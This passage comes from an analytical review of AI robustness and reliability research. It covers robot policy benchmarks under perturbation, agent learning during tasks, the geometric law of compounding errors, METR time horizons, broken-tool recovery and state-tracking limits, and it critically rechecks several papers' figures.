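Their systems are mostly vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The standard test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which good models succeed more than 95% of the time. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made seven kinds of change to those tasks and tested ten models. The table shows percentage success rates for three of the models.

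| Condition | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
| Reworded instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Arm's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |

Changing the background hardly affected OpenVLA-OFT's success rate, but changing the arm's starting pose lowered it by 60 points. When the main camera moved, the version of OpenVLA-OFT with a second camera on the robot's wrist scored 59.7%, while a version without one scored 16.8%. The table gives only one average for each kind of change, so it can't show whether the success rate fell gradually or suddenly as the change grew.

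Some of the apparent robustness was misleading. Rewording the instructions did comparatively little damage, so Fei and colleagues tried deleting them entirely. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without them. When they named a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the arm often carried on with the original task. The model had learned which movement went with which scene and largely ignored the words. A flat response curve can therefore mean either that a system copes with a change or that it ignores the input that changed.

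Newer models do much better on these tests. The X-Era AI Lab reported in *E0.5* (October 2026) that its model of that name scored 88.8% on LIBERO-Plus, including 84.4% with changed cameras and 83.7% with changed starting poses. The overall score is an average over all test variants (Ma, Chen and colleagues, *RoboSeed*, 2026), so kinds of change with more variants count for more. On LIBERO-PRO, a harsher set of changes, E0.5 averaged 55.4%, with 23.1% when objects were moved to new positions and 22.2% when the task changed.

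The same paper compares models on RoboTwin, a benchmark for two-armed robots, after training them only on tidy scenes. When the test scenes were randomised, FastWAM fell from 77.8% to 1.9% and E0.5 fell from 89.3% to 79.9%. The scenes were equally unfamiliar to both models, so the size of the drop depended on the model as well as the scenes.

The X-Era AI Lab attributes E0.5's robustness to its design, which predicts how the three-dimensional scene will change as the arm moves. The lab's experiments only partly support this. In a shorter training run without artificially altered images, the same design scored 86.0% on tidy scenes but 35.0% on randomised ones. Much of E0.5's robustness probably came from the altered images, which widened its training range.

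### Which changes act gradually and which abruptly

*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how success rates change as changes to a robot's hardware become more severe. It keeps the tasks the same and varies the hardware in eleven ways, each at five levels of severity. The eight models tested on every group of tasks averaged 93.2% success with normal hardware. Their average fell to 91.4%, 84.5%, 76.7%, 59.1% and 50.9% as severity increased.

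The average declines fairly steadily, apart from a larger drop between levels 3 and 4. About a third of that drop comes from changing the rate at which the robot receives commands. The levels for that change aren't in order of difficulty, and level 4, the slowest rate, happens to be the worst. These success rates for one model, π0.5, on one group of tasks show how much the curves differ between types of change. Its success rate with normal hardware was 98.4%.

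| Change (mildest to harshest) | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist camera twisted 1° to 15° | 97.4 | 97.2 | 96.8 | 44.0 | 25.2 |
| Robot base moved 1 to 15 cm | 99.2 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 58.2 | 43.4 |
| Main camera moved 5° to 50° | 97.0 | 92.4 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 59.4 |
| Gripper pads 5% to 25% off size | 98.6 | 97.8 | 94.2 | 88.8 | 85.6 |
| Noise in the arm's reported position, 2 to 50 mm | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.0 |

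Moving the wrist camera produced a performance cliff. Twisting it 4° and shifting it 10 mm lowered the model's success rate by less than two points, but at 8° and 20 mm the model lost more than half its successes. A knock could easily move the camera that far. Moving the main camera or altering the gripper pads reduced performance more gradually.

The same change can affect models differently. Moving the main camera by 5° cut X-VLA's score from 97.8% to 37.6% on another group of tasks, while π0.5's score fell by about one point. When Cui and colleagues twisted the wrist camera, NORA, which doesn't use that camera, was unaffected.

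The noise in the last row affected only the arm position sent to the model, while the arm's controller still had the true position. Most models barely use that input because they can locate the arm in the camera images. When Cui and colleagues added the noise to the controller's estimate instead, OpenVLA-OFT scored 98% at 5 mm, 89% at 10 mm and 47% at 20 mm. A real sensor fault would probably affect both, so testing only the model's input would overstate how well the robot tolerates such faults.

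Lowering the command rate caused the most severe collapse. The models had trained with 20 commands a second. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 60% of the time at 10 commands a second, but only 2% of the time at 5. Cui and colleagues had predicted that lowering the rate would have a mild effect.

The collapse has two causes. First, at the normal rate, the arm completes only about 17% of each requested movement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to request large movements. At 5 commands a second, the arm completes about 64% and overshoots (these percentages come from replaying a single sequence). Second, OpenVLA-OFT issues eight commands for each set of images it processes, so at the slow rate the arm moves for 1.6 seconds without new images, compared with 0.4 seconds in training.

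Cui and colleagues then restored the 0.4-second interval between images without changing the command rate. This raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 10% of its normal level to 80%. Giving the model four times as long to finish the task, without restoring the interval, raised the rate to only 21% of normal. As with the cap in the crowd experiment, a small change to the network's input removed most of the performance drop.

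Broader training helped only with the kinds of change it included. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the LIBERO-Plus changes scored 78.7% with the main camera moved, compared with 59.0% for the original. The two scored within two points of each other on changes unrelated to the main camera. All these results come from one simulated arm with one change at a time, so they don't show how a robot performs when its camera has slipped and its gripper is also worn.

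### Agents that learn during the task

The robots in these experiments stopped learning when training ended. Unlike them, a language agent can try an action in an unfamiliar environment, record the result and change its approach.

ByteDance Seed, the AI research group of the company behind TikTok, measured how much this helps in *EdgeBench* (2026), published in July. It gave agents at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks, including scientific analysis, software and games, with feedback along the way. The average score closely followed the curve

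S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the agent approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half of that, and β sets the steepness. This is a logistic curve plotted against the logarithm of time. Single tasks looked quite different, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks, so averaging again hid the jumps.

Claude Opus 4.8, the best of the five models tested at full length, averaged 39.0 out of 100 after two hours and 51.3 after twelve. A complexity level that looks unmanageable after two hours may be manageable after twelve. Claude Opus 4.8 scored only 39.3 on the eight games, just ahead of GPT-5.5 at 39.1.

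A best score could rise just because the agent made more attempts. ByteDance Seed checked this on 17 tasks by comparing one continuous 12-hour run of Opus 4.8 with the best of six separate two-hour runs. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts 36.1, so accumulated experience added about seven points. Newer models also learn faster. On tasks where models started from similar scores, the gain over two hours doubled about every three months between September 2025 and April 2026, so a threshold measured on an older agent may soon be out of date.

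ARC-AGI-3 is a more direct test of novelty. It consists of puzzle games without instructions or a stated goal, so the agent has to work out the rules by playing. Scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) describes settings that let GPT-5.6 keep its earlier reasoning and compress its history when that history grows too long. With both settings on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

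Later results changed just as much with the software around the model:

| Date (2026) | System | Score |
|---|---|---|
| August | Claude Opus 5, model baseline | 30% |
| August | Claude Opus 5 in NVIDIA's agent system | 100% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's harness | 99.9% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's adapter | 100% |

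NVIDIA (2026) published the August figures, which come from different test conditions and so aren't a controlled comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score on the standard harness, and Digital Matters' *GPT-6 Astra Scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives both that score and the one on OpenAI's own harness. Faisal (2026) reports the December figure in *ARC Prize 2026* and adds that the winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition scored 72.56%.

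These results suggest that learning during the task can reduce a drop in performance, and on some games eliminate it, provided the agent keeps what it has learned. It is less clear how much memory contributes, because the standard harness already lets a model carry notes forward, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Neither benchmark increases novelty in measured steps, so nobody can yet plot an agent's performance against novelty with and without learning.

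Learning during a task also requires failed attempts. In one EdgeBench task, an agent had to reconstruct a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. It submitted 224 attempts in 12 hours, and only 27 of them improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point. Failed attempts at data analysis or a puzzle game waste little more than time, but a robot that meets its 17th pedestrian can't learn from dozens of collisions, so it has to cope on the first attempt.

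## Errors that compound over many steps

One failed attempt does little harm when an agent can try again, but on a task made of many dependent steps, a single uncorrected mistake can ruin the result. Such a task can become too hard just by getting longer, even if every step is as easy as the first.

### The geometric law

Suppose an agent does each step correctly with probability r, provided that it did all the earlier steps correctly. This is its per-step reliability. It gets the first two steps right with probability r × r, the first three with probability r × r × r, and so on. For a horizon of H steps,

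success rate = r^H

This geometric law assumes that r is the same at every step and that one wrong step is enough to fail the task. Like a radioactive material, the agent then has a half-life, which is the number of extra steps that halves its success rate:

half-life = ln(0.5) / ln(r) ≈ 0.69 / (1 − r)

| Per-step reliability | Half-life in steps | Success at 10 steps | At 100 steps | At 1,000 steps |
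|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 35% | under 0.01% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Someone testing single steps would barely notice the difference between 99% and 99.9%, but it makes the half-life ten times longer.

Doubling the horizon squares the success rate, because r^(2H) = (r^H)². An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at 10 steps should succeed 81% of the time at 20 steps, 66% at 40 and 43% at 80. Testers can therefore check the law without knowing r, by comparing the success rates at two horizons, one twice as long as the other. If the second rate is well below the square of the first, mistakes are reducing success on long tasks more than the law predicts.

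If every step has the same independent chance of error, success declines gradually as tasks get longer. A fall from 90% to 10% takes about 22 times as many steps (ln 0.1 divided by ln 0.9), so early losses give plenty of warning. But on a long task, a small rise in the error rate per step can cause a cliff. At 100 steps, success falls from 90% to 10% if the error rate rises from 0.1% to 2.3%. A more crowded or less familiar environment could easily add two mistakes per hundred steps.

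### All-or-nothing scoring

Researchers have reported "emergent abilities", skills that small language models lack and larger ones seem to gain abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) uses the same arithmetic to argue that the scoring often creates the jump. Suppose a model's chance p of getting one digit right improves smoothly as models grow. If an answer has L digits and earns credit only when all are right, its expected score is about p^L, which stays near zero for a long time and then rises sharply. The expected number of wrong digits, about L × (1 − p), falls smoothly.

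This table shows the effect for a task with 50 parts, if a mistake in one part doesn't affect the others.

| Reliability on each part | Parts right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 8% |
| 99% | 49.5 | 61% |
| 99.9% | 49.95 | 95% |

Schaeffer and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When only exact answers counted, the ability to produce four or five correct digits seemed to appear suddenly in the largest models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of edits needed to correct them, the improvement became smooth. With more test questions, small models that had seemed to score zero turned out to be right occasionally. In a large public benchmark, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for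 a near miss.

Their argument about model size applies equally to harder environments. Whole-task success can drop sharply even if per-step reliability declines smoothly as complexity rises.

Users often need the whole task done. If one digit of a ten-digit account number is wrong, a bank transfer goes to the wrong account, and the sender gains nothing from the nine correct digits. For the sender, the cliff is real even if accuracy per digit declines smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best score depends on what people want, and they don't deny that some abilities may truly appear abruptly. The smoother score is still useful to testers because it can reveal a decline before whole-task success collapses.

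Some evidence suggests that jumps can also persist under smoother scoring. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) cites Du and colleagues, who found that abilities appear once a model's training error falls below a threshold, and that this threshold remains even with continuous scores. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that results from different random seeds can fall into two separate groups instead of spreading evenly.

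*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) directly compares all-or-nothing scoring with partial credit for agents. Ten open models attempted 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, for a total of 23,392 runs. Each task had three to six parts, and an agent could earn credit for each. The average rate of full success fell from 76% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes to 53% on tasks that take over two hours. The average partial score fell almost as much, from 0.81 to 0.59, so all-or-nothing scoring explains very little of the decline. Many agents fell well short of finishing the long tasks. For one model, GLM-4.5 Air, the share of runs that ended before the agent had finished the first part rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest.

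### Agents that fail sooner than the law predicts

Mittal, whose hidden-chain results appeared earlier, tested the geometric law itself. The full study covers 10,664 runs and nine models with 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters. In four separate tasks, agents had to follow the hidden chain, update account balances, track a variable through repeated reassignments, and apply a series of edits to a short string. For each of the 36 pairs of model and task, Mittal compared a geometric curve, a straight line and a threshold using AIC, a standard score for comparing fitted curves. The geometric curve fitted best in 28 pairs. In the other eight, success stayed nearly perfect up to some horizon and then dropped.

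The best of the three curves may still describe the data poorly, especially with at most five horizons to fit. The squaring check shows how far the hidden-chain results depart from the law. Each prediction in this table is the square of the success rate at half as many hops, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | 4 hops | 8 hops, predicted | 8 hops, observed | 16 hops, predicted | 16 hops, observed |
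|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100 | 100 | 87 | 76 | 13 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100 | 100 | 67 | 45 | 27 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93 | 86 | 67 | 45 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100 | 100 | 20 | 4 | 7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73 | 53 | 7 | under 1 | 13 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 47 | 22 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All six models did worse at 8 hops than the law predicts, and the three whose accuracy was still high enough to fall much further also did worse than predicted at 16. Each point seems to be based on 15 runs, so some of these gaps could be chance, such as DeepSeek-V3's 27% against a predicted 45%. GPT-4o-mini's fall is too large to be chance. Its perfect score at 4 hops is consistent with a true rate as low as 80%, which would still predict at least 63% at 8 hops, but it scored 20%, with an upper bound of 45%. The result is closer for Qwen2.5-72B at 16 hops, where the lowest plausible prediction is 39% and the upper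 bound on the observed rate is 38%.

The table omits three models. One failed every run. The other two did better on some longer chains than on shorter ones, and Qwen2.5-7B rose from 7% at 4 hops to 33% at 16, which accumulating mistakes can't explain. Formatting may be part of the problem, since Mittal found that 21% of all runs included a turn the software couldn't read as a valid action.

Mittal's projections for longer tasks are too unreliable to plan a deployment around. Mittal projects success rates of 42% at 8 steps and 24% at 100 from a mean per-step reliability of 0.61, but 0.61^8 is about 2% and 0.61^100 is effectively zero. Mittal may have raised the reliability of each model-task pair to the power of the number of steps and then averaged the results. A few pairs with reliability close to 1 would then keep the average high, but the paper doesn't give this explanation.

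The cliffs at 8 and 16 hops also occurred in old models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, which both date from 2024. The agents of December 2026 are far more capable. Mittal argues that every agent must eventually collapse because r, the per-step reliability, never reaches 1. That is true under the law, but an agent with a per-step reliability of 99.99% would still complete half of all tasks that take 6,900 steps.

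### Why averages fall more slowly

Khanal and colleagues also concluded that success falls faster than the geometric law predicts. They sorted tasks by how long a person would need, and treated medium tasks (5 to 30 minutes) as twice as long as short ones, and long tasks (30 minutes to two hours) as four times as long. They supported the conclusion with Mistral Nemo's result on medium tasks and Qwen3 30B's on long ones. Applying the same multiples to all ten models gives a more mixed picture (all figures are percentages):

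| Model | Short | Medium, predicted | Medium, observed | Long, predicted | Long, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 79 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 88 | 96 | 78 | 79 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94 | 88 | 94 | 78 | 82 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93 | 86 | 93 | 74 | 85 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81 | 65 | 60 | 43 | 44 |
| Qwen3 30B | 76 | 57 | 48 | 33 | 22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75 | 56 | 44 | 31 | 37 |
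| Mistral Small 3.2 | 74 | 54 | 53 | 30 | 63 |
| Mistral Nemo | 54 | 29 | 12 | 8 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 6 | 9 | under 1 | 2 |
| Average | 76 | 58 | 60 | 34 | 51 |

On long tasks, only Qwen3 30B fell clearly below its prediction. Several models dropped steeply between short and medium tasks and then levelled off.

The multiples are also guesses, because the time a task takes a person is a poor predictor of how many steps an agent will take. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length needed 15 to 25. That probably explains why the average partial score barely changed with length on document tasks (0.74 to 0.71) but fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks.

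Some failures on long tasks may come from the test's own limits. Khanal and colleagues ended a run when the agent reached a maximum number of steps (their paper gives both 50 and 70), used too much text or kept repeating the same call. A step limit can create a cliff by itself, since no agent can finish a task that needs 80 steps in 70.

Applying the law to an average success rate can be misleading, as the last row of the table shows. If all ten models had the average success rate on short tasks, 76.3%, the law would predict 34% on long ones. The observed average was 50.5%. Most of the difference arises because the models' success rates vary. For example, a model that succeeds 90% of the time and one that succeeds 50% of the time average 70%. On a task four times as long, the law predicts 66% for the better model and 6% for the worse one. Their average is then 36%, mostly because of the better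 model, whereas applying the law to the 70% average gives only 24% (0.7^4).

Averaging the ten separate predictions for long tasks gives 46%, so differences between the models account for about 12 points of the 17-point gap. Such differences may also explain why Mittal's pooled results decline more slowly than the law predicts. The log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with each doubling of the horizon, whereas on a single geometric curve they always fall by at least 0.69.

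Differences in difficulty between tasks have the same effect within one model. Khanal and colleagues cite results from τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, on which OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts at retail tasks. If it had the same 61% chance on every task, it would succeed eight times in a row on only 2% of them. It did so on 25%, so some tasks must have been reliably easy for it and others reliably hard.

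### METR's time horizons and the half-life model

METR tested stronger models on much longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the "50% time horizon", the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. According to a summary in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), the best models of March 2025 almost always succeeded on tasks that take a person under four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks of over four hours.

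The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in 2025 that a constant half-life could explain these results. In his model, an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, so its half-life determines its success rate at every task length. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50% horizon (ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32), and 99% of the time on tasks 1/69 as long.

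METR's published 80% horizons can be used to check the constant half-life model. For GPT-5, which had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes. The measured value was 25 minutes, as *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted at the time. For Claude Opus 4.6, which had a 50% horizon of about twelve hours, the model predicts 3.9 hours, but the fitted curve gave a little over one hour. Both curves are therefore flatter than a constant half-life allows.

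Failures on very easy tasks explain part of this. When METR counted those failures as passes for Opus 4.6, the model's 80% point was over two hours, much closer to the 2.9 hours that the half-life model predicts from the same altered record. Differences in difficulty between tasks of similar length probably explain more. Under a constant half-life, GPT-5 should have about a 50% chance of success on every task of about two hours, but on most such tasks it either always succeeded or always failed.

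Ord's model is still useful as a warning about how hard high reliability is to reach. In the model, an agent with a half-life of twelve hours reaches 99% reliability only on tasks of about ten minutes or less. The measured curves are flatter than the model's, so the actual limit may be even shorter. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

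The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks hardly became more difficult for AI between 2 and 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily above 30 minutes. Going from 30 minutes to five hours therefore increases difficulty much more than going from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases in time. A tester who sees steady results on tasks of up to 30 minutes can't assume that they will continue on longer ones.

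The human times are also uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way. The horizons' doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

At that rate, any threshold will soon be out of date. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR, puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours, less than half that of Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. Under Ord's model, the chance of a fatal mistake per minute of human work fell from about 0.5% for GPT-5 to 0.1% for Opus 4.6 in roughly six months.

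The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon is wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to make the model fail. Since May 2026 METR has warned that any estimate above 16 hours is unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, adds tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Models kept improving on tasks where a computer can check the answer but were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

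### Undetected errors and broken tools

The geometric law treats every mistake as fatal, but a good agent can notice a mistake and fix it. If it errs with probability e at each step and repairs a fraction c of its errors in time, its effective per-step reliability is

r = 1 − e × (1 − c)

An agent that makes an error on 2% of steps and repairs none of them completes 13% of 100-step tasks. If it repairs nine errors out of ten, it completes 82%. An environment that hides mistakes from the agent could plausibly cause a cliff by preventing these repairs. The completion rate could then fall from 82% to 13% even if the error rate stayed at 2%.

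Mittal found that agents rarely recover once they go wrong. Per-step accuracy averaged 0.58 in the first third of long runs and 0.44 in the last third. Mittal interprets this drop as a sign that the risk of failure rises during the task, but accuracy would fall even if the risk were constant. An agent that gets 95% of steps right and cannot recover from a mistake is still on track 77% of the time after 5 steps and 28% of the time after 25. To show that the risk rises, Mittal would have to measure how often mistakes occur in runs that had none up to that point.

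When Mittal shortened agents' histories to a summary and the most recent turns, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 per doubling of the horizon, compared with 0.44 with the full history. Mittal suggests this happened because the agents lost the record of their own earlier reasoning. The next section covers a separate cause of failure, losing track of the state of the world. Khanal and colleagues gave models a notepad for saving observations, but it lowered their partial scores on long tasks or left them unchanged.

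*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin et al., 2026) tested recovery directly by breaking the tools that agents rely on. The benchmark has 327 retail tasks, such as finding the status of a refund, and 1,665 tools. An agent has to search for tools and chain at least five calls, using the result of one as the input to another. In the normal version, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 solved 51.9%.

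In the harder versions, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the necessary tools with faulty ones but always left at least one working route to the answer. GPT-5.4's success rate fell to around 30% when only one route remained, and to 11.4% when that route was the longest available. Both conditions left one working route, so a tester who varied only the number of broken tools would have missed the second drop.

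The kind of fault also mattered. Some replacement tools returned an error message, some had a similar name but a different function, and some silently returned a wrong value, such as "tuna" for a refund status. Silent faults did the most damage to every model that Liu and colleagues tested this way. Agents never passed an error message to another tool as data, but they reused a silently wrong value in 42% of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 56%. Every later call may then look valid while taking the agent further from the answer.

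Most failed runs started well, even when no tools had been replaced. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failed runs, the agent made some progress, took a wrong turn and never made progress again. Only 3% of failures across four models involved a partial recovery, though this isn't the overall recovery rate because it excludes runs in which the agent recovered and then succeeded. Before 78% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a tool that would have moved the task forward.

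Liu and colleagues intercepted wrong final answers and told the agent to keep exploring, up to five times per task, but most models gained less than five percentage points.

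## Language agents with too much state to track

A language agent can choose sensible actions and still fail because it is wrong about the state of its task. The state is the set of current facts that matter to the task, such as which container holds the key, which doors are locked and which orders have shipped. Each action changes some of these facts and relies on others. One explanation for sudden drops in performance as tasks grow more complex is that an agent can accurately track only a limited number of interacting facts. It would rarely make tracking errors until a task exceeded that limit, and would then make them within a few steps.

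Song and Cai tested this idea in June 2026 in three simulated environments. StatefulPuzzle is the object-moving puzzle described earlier. In GraphNav, the agent has to reach a target room through doors that may need keys or switches. In ToolDAG, the agent runs a series of software tools, each of which needs results from earlier ones.

The experiments separately varied state size, which is the number of facts to track, and state dependency, which is the number of conditions that must hold before an action is valid. The main grid combined state sizes of 5, 10, 20 and 40 with dependencies of 1, 2, 4 and 6. The agent made 100 runs of up to 40 steps for each combination.

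In StatefulPuzzle, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded every time at size 5 and never at size 20. Dependency, the number of conditions per action, mattered mainly at size 10, where more conditions meant fewer successes. In GraphNav, size and dependency both lowered the success rate, so the agent could handle more rooms when the doors were simple. In ToolDAG, dependency lowered the success rate even at size 5. A tester who increased only the number of facts, with one condition per action, would therefore set the limit too high for GraphNav and ToolDAG.

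A finer scan of StatefulPuzzle at the lowest dependency put the fall at these sizes:

| Model | State size at the fall |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 9.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-4o | 15.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 18.9 |

GPT-4o-mini has the highest threshold, though it is cheaper and generally weaker than GPT-4o. These figures therefore don't support Song and Cai's conclusion that stronger models reach the boundary later. General ability is evidently a poor guide to where a model's performance drops sharply on this puzzle.

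### What goes wrong first

The agent in these experiments keeps a written record of the world. At each step, one model call uses the record to pick an action, and another updates the record after seeing the result. A third call checks the action but cannot stop it. Song and Cai compared the record with the simulator's true state after every step. They counted the record as failed once its average accuracy over a short window dropped below one half, and noted when the agent first tried an action that the true state did not allow.

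The record failed before the first invalid action in 71% to 78% of failed runs near the cliff, depending on the environment and model. Both failures came at the same step in 22% to 26% of these runs, and the invalid action came first in at most 3%. In every environment, the record failed a median of two steps before the invalid action. For Haiku 4.5 in StatefulPuzzle, the record was 84% accurate three steps before the first invalid action, 68% two steps before, 51% one step before, and 39% at the action itself.

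The experiment's design makes this order likely, because the call that picks actions relies on the record, and the most obvious way for that call to go wrong is an error in the record. The percentages also cover only runs in which both failures occurred, so they exclude any run in which the agent kept a perfect record but planned badly and ran out of steps without trying an invalid action. The result shows that bad records usually come before bad actions in this agent, but not that bad records cause most of its failures.

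### A limit or a rising error rate

The main grid doubles the state size at each level, so the fall between 10 and 20 facts is spread over ten added facts. The finer scan shows where each model's fall occurs, but not how many added facts it spans. Song and Cai's statistical test requires a drop of more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring levels. A loss of four points per added fact would pass that test, because it adds up to 40 points between 10 and 20 facts.

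Their choice of main environment also favoured a drop. They ran a pilot with ten runs at each level of dependency and kept only environments where success fell steadily and both models lost at least 20 points, or two runs in ten, between two neighbouring levels. Only StatefulPuzzle qualified. The bias is limited, because the pilot varied dependency while the main cliff is in state size. The two rejected environments also went from success to failure as size grew, though less clearly than StatefulPuzzle.

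Song and Cai argue that accumulating errors would produce a gradual decline, so a sharp one points to a limit on what the agent can track. The results do rule out the simplest kind of accumulation, in which the agent has the same small chance of losing each fact at each step. In that case, quadrupling the number of facts would reduce the success rate to its fourth power. A perfect score in 100 runs at size 5 is consistent with a true success rate as low as 96%, which would fall to 85% at size 20, but the agent scored zero at that size.

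An error rate that rises steadily with state size can still produce the same result without any limit. Suppose that the chance of a fatal mistake at each step is 1.7% at size 14 and grows by half with every added fact. The geometric law from the previous section then gives these success rates over 40 steps:

| State size | Fatal mistakes per step | Success over 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.04% | 98% |
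| 10 | 0.34% | 87% |
| 12 | 0.76% | 74% |
| 14 | 1.7% | 50% |
| 16 | 3.8% | 21% |
| 20 | 19% | under 0.1% |

This calculation includes no special change at 14, yet its success rates look much like Song and Cai's. To tell a limit from a steady rise in errors, a tester would have to measure the error rate per step at each size and look for a jump. Task length may also matter. The cap is 40 steps at every size, but larger puzzles may need more moves, which would give the agent more chances to make mistakes.

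*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes a test in which an older ChatGPT model had to give the full state of a small environment after every change. Accuracy fell as the changes accumulated, and the growing complexity of the state could not explain all of the loss. This supports the idea that the length of the sequence matters in its own right. Adding more worked examples to the prompt helped, but only for a limited number of steps.

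### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known report of a collapse, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), came from Apple a year earlier. It tested reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer, on four puzzles that can be made larger without changing their rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
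| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 | 7 to 9 disks |
| Checker Jumping | Swap n red checkers with n blue ones | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless their own is there | 11 for n = 3 | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Rearrange n stacked blocks | Roughly n | Varies widely with settings |

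The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini. Claude and DeepSeek could write up to 64,000 tokens (pieces of words) per answer, and each model attempted each puzzle size 25 times. On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium ones the reasoning models did better, and on hard ones both kinds scored close to zero. As the puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models began to write less, although most were still well below their token limits. Giving them the exact procedure for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping did not help.

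Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests were at fault. A full list of moves for a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle can exceed the output limit, and one model had stopped partway, writing "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but models still scored zero for not solving it. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) makes the same criticism of River Crossing. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded with very high accuracy, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise figure.

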